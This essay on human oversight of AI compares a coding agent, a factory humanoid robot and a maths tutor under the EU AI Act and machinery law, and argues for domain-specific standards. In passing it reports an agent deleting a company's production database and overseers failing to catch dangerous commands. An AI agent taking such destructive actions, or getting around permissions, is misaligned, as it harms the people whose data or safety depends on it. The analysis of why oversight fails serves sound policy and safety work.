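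Common measurements are more informative, though deployments with the same score can cause different amounts of harm. Suppose 20 harmful actions a year reach the overseer in each deployment, and each overseer catches 95 per cent of them, so one gets through. In one deployment the company restores a table from a backup in 40 minutes, in another a pupil gets a confusing explanation, and in the third a factory worker loses a finger. A standard could therefore fix how to measure a catch rate, including how many faults to plant and what counts as a catch, but each domain would need its own pass mark. Some harms also need their own measure, such as a delayed test without AI for the tutor's pupils.

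A common mechanism does not work, as the table shows.

| Mechanism required everywhere | Coding agent | Factory robot | Maths tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every action | Wears out the engineer | Impossible at thousands of movements an hour | Takes longer than the lesson |
| A button cuts the power | May leave a database change half finished | The robot falls | Safe, but weeks too late for dependence on answers |
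| A person reviews the result | Works for code, too late for a deletion | Too late for an injury | Helps only with the next lesson |
| The system holds back its answer until the user has tried | Defeats the purpose of the agent | Has no meaning | Often sensible |

Official documents have nevertheless proposed a single mechanism. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, quotes an international technical report stating that high-risk AI systems should have a qualified human who authorises automated decisions. This is reasonable for a loan application, but a humanoid robot that waited for authorisation before each correction to its balance would fall before anyone had read the request.

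### Which of the three the AI Act covers

The nearest thing to a single legal standard is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The European Commission describes two kinds of high-risk system. The first is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. The second is a system whose intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement.

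A coding agent that works on a rental company's database isn't high-risk by either route, because software development isn't a listed high-risk use and the database isn't a regulated product. An agent like the one that deleted PocketOS's records could therefore work for a European company without being subject to Article 14, although data protection law would still cover the customers' details. Article 14 could apply if the provider intended the agent for a listed purpose, such as a safety role in critical digital infrastructure.

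Whether the tutor counts as high-risk depends on what it does. The listed education uses are deciding admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. A tutor that only gives hints is probably not high-risk, but one that marks pupils' work and uses the marks to steer what they study next probably is. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. A tutor that tracks each pupil's weaknesses may well do that.

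Whether the humanoid counts as high-risk depends largely on what its AI does. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes AI that serves only convenience, performance or quality control from the definition of a safety component. The definition still covers AI whose failure would endanger people. A model that only chooses which part to pick up, behind a separate controller that limits speed and force, may fall outside the definition. The balancing software can hardly fall outside it, because people could get hurt if it failed. But that software makes the robot high-risk only if the law also requires an outside assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires one for machine-learning systems with "self-evolving" behaviour that perform safety functions, and it is debatable whether this includes a network that stops learning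 before release.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk, although it can help to show that the system's own task is a minor one. This closes a loophole in older EU data protection rules, which restrict decisions that are "solely" automated. As Laux explains, an employee who nominally takes the final decision can be enough to exempt a system from those rules. Companies therefore have a reason to hire someone simply to approve the system's decisions.

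| Deployment | High-risk under the AI Act? | When the oversight rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with a production database | No, unless its intended purpose is on the list | Never, or December 2, 2027 if listed |
| Humanoid robot in a factory cell | Probably, if its AI affects safety and the law requires an outside assessment | By August 2, 2028, through machinery law |
| Maths tutor | Yes if it evaluates pupils' learning, probably not if it only helps with exercises | December 2, 2027 |

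Systems for listed uses originally had to comply from August 2, 2026, and those in regulated products from August 2, 2027. The amendment postponed both dates because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the rules start do not have to comply until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A company could therefore release an AI tutor in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to private schools without complying. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, so how many remain exempt will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

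### Article 14, clause by clause

The July amendment left Article 14 itself alone. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* has five paragraphs.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A robot maker, for example, cannot leave it to the factory using the robot to work out how to stop it. The rules on testing before release are mainly in other articles.

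The second sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A pupil trying to coax answers out of a tutor is clearly foreseeable misuse. The harm is harder to fit into those three categories, because a term of poor learning damages neither health nor safety. A lawyer could appeal to the right to education, but would struggle to show that a pupil who learned less algebra than expected had lost a fundamental right.

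The third paragraph makes the measures depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the organisation using the system to put in place, or do both. For the humanoid, the maker would build in the controlled stop and the factory would install the light curtain. This paragraph lets one law cover very different systems because it requires suitable oversight without specifying what counts as suitable.

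The fourth lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies that list to all three deployments, as if the coding agent were also high-risk.

| The overseer can | Coding agent | Humanoid robot | Maths tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Knows which passwords and databases the agent can reach | Knows which loads and floors the stop works on | Knows that teaching gets worse in long chats, and gets an alert |
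| (b) Remain aware of over-reliance on it | Notices a habit of approving by reflex | Doesn't trust a "safe to stop" reading blindly | Doesn't mistake a fluent explanation for a good one |
| (c) Interpret its output | Sees the exact target and the number of records | Can tell "standing still" from "safe to approach" | Sees which answers the pupil found alone |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse its output | Refuses a command or restores a backup | Refuses a restart, but cannot reverse an injury | Corrects an explanation or changes the next exercise |
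| (e) Interrupt it and bring it to a safe state | Cancels or completes the current change | Gets it standing, then into a harness | Ends the chat and helps in person |

Clauses (a), (c), (d) and (e) correspond closely to two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an effective overseer: knowledge of the system and power over it. Clause (b) touches on a third, self-control, but only requires that people can stay aware of automation bias. An engineer may know about this bias and still approve the fortieth prompt without reading it. Article 14 does not cover the fourth condition, fitting intentions, so a provider could meet every clause and still hand the system to a developer whose deadline pushes them to approve its actions. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but this does not remove the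 deadline pressure.

Clause (d) would also be awkward if it applied without exception. Laux writes that some aircraft manufacturers use "hard automation", which lets the flight system overrule the pilot to prevent a mistake, while others let the pilot make the final decision. A robot maker faces the same choice in deciding whether a worker can freeze a humanoid's legs mid-step. When the law was being drafted, the European Parliament proposed that people should not interfere where this would increase the risk. The final text has no such exception, so a robot maker who wants to block a dangerous override has to rely on the words "appropriate and proportionate".

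The fifth paragraph is the only part of Article 14 that prescribes an exact mechanism, and it covers a single domain, the remote identification of people, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this is legally considered disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. None of the three deployments comes under this paragraph.

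### What a stop has to achieve

Clause (e) calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The safe state matters most, because a button can halt all three systems but leave only one of them reliably safe.

The effect of stopping the coding agent partway depends largely on how it changes the database. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent uses a transaction, an engineer who stops it halfway cancels the transaction and keeps the old records. But canceling the transaction cannot recall a delete request that the agent has already sent to a cloud provider.

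| | Coding agent | Humanoid robot | Maths tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the stop should do | End the session, then cancel or complete the current change | Bring the robot to a balanced standstill | Pause or end the chat |
| How long the result stays safe | Indefinitely, if nothing is still running elsewhere | Until the battery runs out or the software fails | Indefinitely, for most pupils |
| What somebody must do next | Check the provider's machines for unfinished requests | Attach the harness and turn off the power | Help the pupil with the question |

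Stopping the tutor is simple but does little to reduce its main harm. It can also cause harm if the screen goes blank just after the pupil has told the tutor about something distressing. In that case, a safe stop would include handing the pupil over to an adult, which England's education standards already call for when a product detects distress.

The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops on most machines but exempts those where one would not reduce the risk. A standard for AI could follow this approach by requiring a provider to name the safe state, show that the system reaches it in time, and state how long it lasts. An engineer could test each of these claims whether the stop was a physical button or software.

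### Why the robot comes under a different law

Until July, machinery was in the part of the AI Act where Article 14 would have applied directly, so a robot's manufacturer would have had to satisfy both the Act and the product's own safety law. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply. In exchange, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements, including human oversight, and apply by August 2, 2028.

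The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. A humanoid robot that a factory buys in spring 2027 will therefore have to meet general machinery rules on stops, guards and control systems, but there may be no specific rules on overseeing its AI for another year or more. The Commission could close this gap before the August 2028 deadline.

This arrangement is meant to keep the goal the same while letting the mechanism differ. It could work well, because people who know machinery can turn "a halt in a safe state" into a stopping distance in metres. The risk is that the two laws will diverge over time. The amendment requires a "consistent" level of protection, but that is hard to check when one law covers fundamental rights as well as safety and the other was written for machinery such as presses and saws.

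### The standards that are missing

Article 14 gives no numbers, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard, and once the EU cites it in its Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the law. Companies can comply in some other way, but then they have to show themselves that they meet the law.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, including one on measures and procedures for human oversight. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed to exceptional measures, such as having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the end of 2026. A year later, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the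 European Parliament's *AI Act*. A tutoring company that follows that standard will have a recognised way of organising its work but no presumption that a teacher can oversee its AI tutor effectively. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published guidance on Article 14 that may help but doesn't carry that presumption.

The delay has technical as well as bureaucratic causes. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) attributes part of the difficulty to the technology, whose behaviour is partly random and depends on its training data. A bolt that holds 500 kilograms in a test will very probably do so again next week, but an AI tutor that withholds an answer today may give it to the next pupil who words the question differently. A standard therefore has to specify how many attempts count as a test and how many failures are acceptable.

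The first oversight standard could cover more than its drafters expected. The July amendment lets machinery manufacturers rely on standards written for the AI Act until machinery has AI standards of its own. Makers of exam-marking systems and walking robots could then use the same standard. If its drafters assume that oversight means a person at a desk checking recommendations, a robot maker could follow the standard faithfully and still have no guidance on how to stop a robot mid-step.

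Outsiders have trouble finding out what the drafters have in mind. In July 2025, a civil society organisation complained that standards bodies do not have to publish who works on the standards or the minutes of their meetings with the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman questions Commission’s lack of transparency*. The EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, closed the case on November 25, 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, 2026). But two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request for more openness. Openness matters more for oversight standards than for a standard on the width of a plug, because someone has to decide how many dangerous commands an overseer may miss, and the people whose data is at risk have no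 obvious way to find out who that is.

### What machinery standards do differently

Machinery engineers have long had to write rules for machines as different as a bread slicer and a crane. They use three levels of standard, known as types A, B and C.

A single type A standard, ISO 12100, sets out general principles for every machine. Under it, designers first remove a hazard if they can, then guard against what remains, and only then rely on warnings and instructions. Type B standards cover matters that many machines share, such as emergency stops or the distance between a light curtain and the danger. Type C standards cover one kind of machine, such as industrial robots. If a type C standard departs from a more general one, designers follow the type C standard.

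The third level lets experts correct a general rule that would do harm in their field. The first two ensure that some rules apply to every new machine. Nobody has finished a type C standard for balancing robots, but a factory can still use the general method of risk assessment and the formula for the curtain.

Oversight of AI could follow the same plan:

| Level | What it would contain | Example |
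|---|---|---|
| General principles | Describe each kind of action, name the worst harm, choose a method that can act in time, measure whether it works | Remove the agent's production password before relying on anyone's attention |
| Shared methods | How to design an approval gate, test an interruption control, plant faults and report the results | A deletion prompt gives the exact target and the number of records |
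| Particular deployments | Which methods to use, the pass marks and the exceptions | For tutors, a delayed test without AI. For humanoids, a measured stop in mid-step |

The order of the general principles carries over to AI particularly well. Software companies often start by telling users to double-check an AI system's work, which is the equivalent of a warning label, the measure machinery designers put last.

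Other parts would transfer less easily. The curtain formula works because people walk at about the same speed in every factory, and an engineer can look that speed up. But how often a person notices a bad command varies with the prompt, the hour and the number of earlier prompts, so a standard on approval gates would have to require each company to measure its own rate. A switch's published failure rate can also stay accurate for years, whereas a new model can change an agent's behaviour overnight.

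A type C standard can also take several years to write, while AI companies release new models every few weeks. The detailed standards should therefore describe the deployment and its harms, which change slowly, and not any particular model's weaknesses. For example, a standard could refer to "access to a live customer database", which will mean much the same in 2030.

The most serious difficulty is that the third level depends on someone being able to tell what kind of machine they are dealing with. This is easy for a bread slicer or a crane, whose function stays the same, but a general-purpose agent may write code, answer a pupil's question and send instructions to a robot in a single day.

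### What separate standards let through

The best argument for having at least some common rules is that without them, a system that belongs to no domain has no oversight standard. The coding agent shows that this can happen even under a broad law. It can destroy a company's records in nine seconds, yet Article 14 does not cover it because the Act classifies systems by intended purpose. The list of uses is exhaustive until the Commission formally adds to it, so the law will usually lag behind new uses.

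A rule based on what an action can do would have fewer gaps. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a November 2026 statement by the EU's scientific and ethics advisers, recommends stronger testing and human oversight for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. An agent that can delete a live database meets the last criterion in any business. The rule would also need a threshold, because emptying a folder of temporary files is irreversible too but doesn't need a legal framework.

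A common standard would also make overseers easier to compare, though this is a smaller benefit. An insurer or hospital choosing between two agents can learn little by comparing one company's "94 per cent approval rate" with another's "robust human review". If both companies had to plant the same number of faults and report misses and false alarms in the same way, the buyer could see which overseer had caught more faults in that domain. The buyer would still learn very little by comparing the result with a robot's.

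The United Kingdom wants countries to agree on goals. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is attractive because countries with very different laws could sign it, but it could do harm if someone turned the goal of human control into a required mechanism. For example, a person must stay in control of whether a humanoid robot works near people and under what limits, but would be too slow to trigger the robot's stop.

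### When oversight becomes a formality

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect. Green also argues that the policies can make things worse, because an agency can more easily adopt a faulty algorithm when it can point to a human who supposedly corrects it. That person may then take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

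Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency should justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public should be able to review both. For a coding agent, that would mean running a seeded-fault test before the agent gets its production password, instead of promising that an engineer will monitor it.

The evidence behind this criticism comes largely from people who received a prediction, such as a risk score, and then made a decision. The criticism could be too pessimistic about a teacher who knows the pupil, or an engineer who sees one well-explained prompt a day. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which suggests that the problem extends to agents. A single standard that required "human approval" everywhere would probably spread the problem further, since the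 easiest way to comply is to add an approval button.

Laux accepts much of the criticism and replies that institutions should be designed on the assumption that overseers will fail. Democracies do this with politicians, whose terms end and whose decisions courts can review. Laux notes that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear a human is involved, so weak oversight can leave them worse off than if they knew there was none. Laux separates overseers who can change a decision before it takes effect, like an engineer at an approval gate, from those who correct it later, like a teacher reading transcripts. Either kind may lack competence or have the wrong incentives.

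Laux proposes six principles, mainly for public bodies. A company with a coding agent could apply them like this:

| Principle | Possible use with a coding agent |
|---|---|
| Justification | Explain in writing why a person approves these commands, and what shows that the person catches errors |
| Periodical mandates | Let an engineer's authority to approve expire after six months unless a new test supports it |
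| Collective decisions | Require two people to approve the deletion of a whole customer table |
| Limited competence of institutions | Stop the team that approves commands from also rewriting the approval rules |
| Justiciability and accountability | Give customers who lose data a way to challenge the decision |
| Transparency | Publish how many planted faults the overseers missed |

These principles are more demanding than Article 14 and would make box-ticking harder, though not impossible. If the second of two approvers simply trusts the first, for example, only one check has taken place. The principles also can't make up for a method that doesn't suit the domain. A committee with rotating members, clear accountability and full transparency still couldn't react fast enough to stop a robot from falling. The principles are best used after someone has established that a person can intervene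 in time.

### A coding agent that changes a robot's software

Suppose a factory asks a coding agent to smooth its humanoid robot's movements because the robot keeps dropping parts when it brakes. The agent edits one number in the control software so that the robot slows down more gently. The robot stops dropping parts, but it now takes up to 1.4 seconds to come to a standstill instead of 1.0.

The factory had placed its light curtain for the old stopping time. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 64 centimetres in the additional 0.4 seconds, so the minimum distance rises from 1.8 metres to about 2.4. Nothing looks different, but someone who walks through the curtain can now reach the robot while it is still moving.

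| Standard in force | What happens | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Software rules only | The tests pass, an engineer reads the one-line change, and the old version is easy to restore | The change goes live and nobody measures the stop |
| Robot rules only | The factory must repeat its stopping tests after a software change | The factory catches the fault, if anyone tells the robot team |
| One mechanism for everything, such as human approval | An engineer sees one number become another and approves | The change goes live with a signature |
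| A common goal, with the mechanism chosen by where the effect lands | The change counts as a robot change as soon as the agent proposes it | The stopping tests reveal the problem before release |

The software rules fail even though everyone follows them. Code under version control is easy to undo, so a sensible policy for a coding agent would let this edit through with little scrutiny, but reverting the edit would not undo an injury it had already caused. The robot rules contain the right test, but they depend on a message from people who may not know that they have changed anything important. Using one mechanism for both domains would add an approval step without providing any new information.

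The common goal does better because it starts from the harm and works backwards to the code. In practice, the factory would need to do the following:

1. **Mark the robot's code.** Anything that can affect its movement, balance or stopping gets a label that the agent cannot remove.
2. **Let the agent propose changes but not install them.** It should have no password for the robot.
3. **Use two reviewers with different knowledge.** A programmer checks whether the code does what it should, and a safety engineer works out what it does to the stop.
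4. **Repeat the stopping tests on a harness.** If the robot now needs 1.4 seconds, the factory either rejects the change or moves the curtain before anyone enters the cell.
5. **Install the software while the robot is supported.** The factory should keep the old version ready and record which version is running. The Machinery Regulation requires a log of safety software versions that goes back five years.

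The factory also needs separate stop controls for the agent and the robot. Halting the agent's session prevents further edits, but the robot keeps running the software it already has. Pressing the robot's emergency stop halts the robot, perhaps more slowly than before, but the agent keeps writing code. Either control alone could satisfy a standard that required only that "the system" have a stop button.

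The law only partly settles who is responsible. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, AI systems that act together for a listed high-risk purpose count as one system, including agents that coordinate through linked actions. This principle is sensible, but the guidelines apply it to the list of uses and not to machinery. An agent that edits the software once seems like a tool, but one that adjusts the braking every night using the day's data is harder to separate from the robot. Under the Machinery Regulation, a factory that makes a "substantial modification" takes on the duties of a manufacturer, which can be expensive. A software change, even to a single number, can qualify if the maker had not planned for it and it creates a risk that requires certain additional protection.

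Assessors of such systems would need to understand both the physical product and the AI that controls it. The July amendment sorts assessment bodies by both product type and technology, and puts agentic AI in a category for emerging technologies. A similar scheme would suit the robot, because an expert on brakes may not know how a coding agent gets around a missing permission, while someone who specializes in agents may never have seen a humanoid robot fall.

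This approach depends on knowing where the code will run. To speed up the company's website, the agent might edit a shared library, which is code that several programs use, and see no sign that the robot uses it too. The factory therefore needs an up-to-date list of everything the robot's software depends on, and an automatic check that compares each change with the list. Until it has both, it should treat any code that could reach the robot as robot software.
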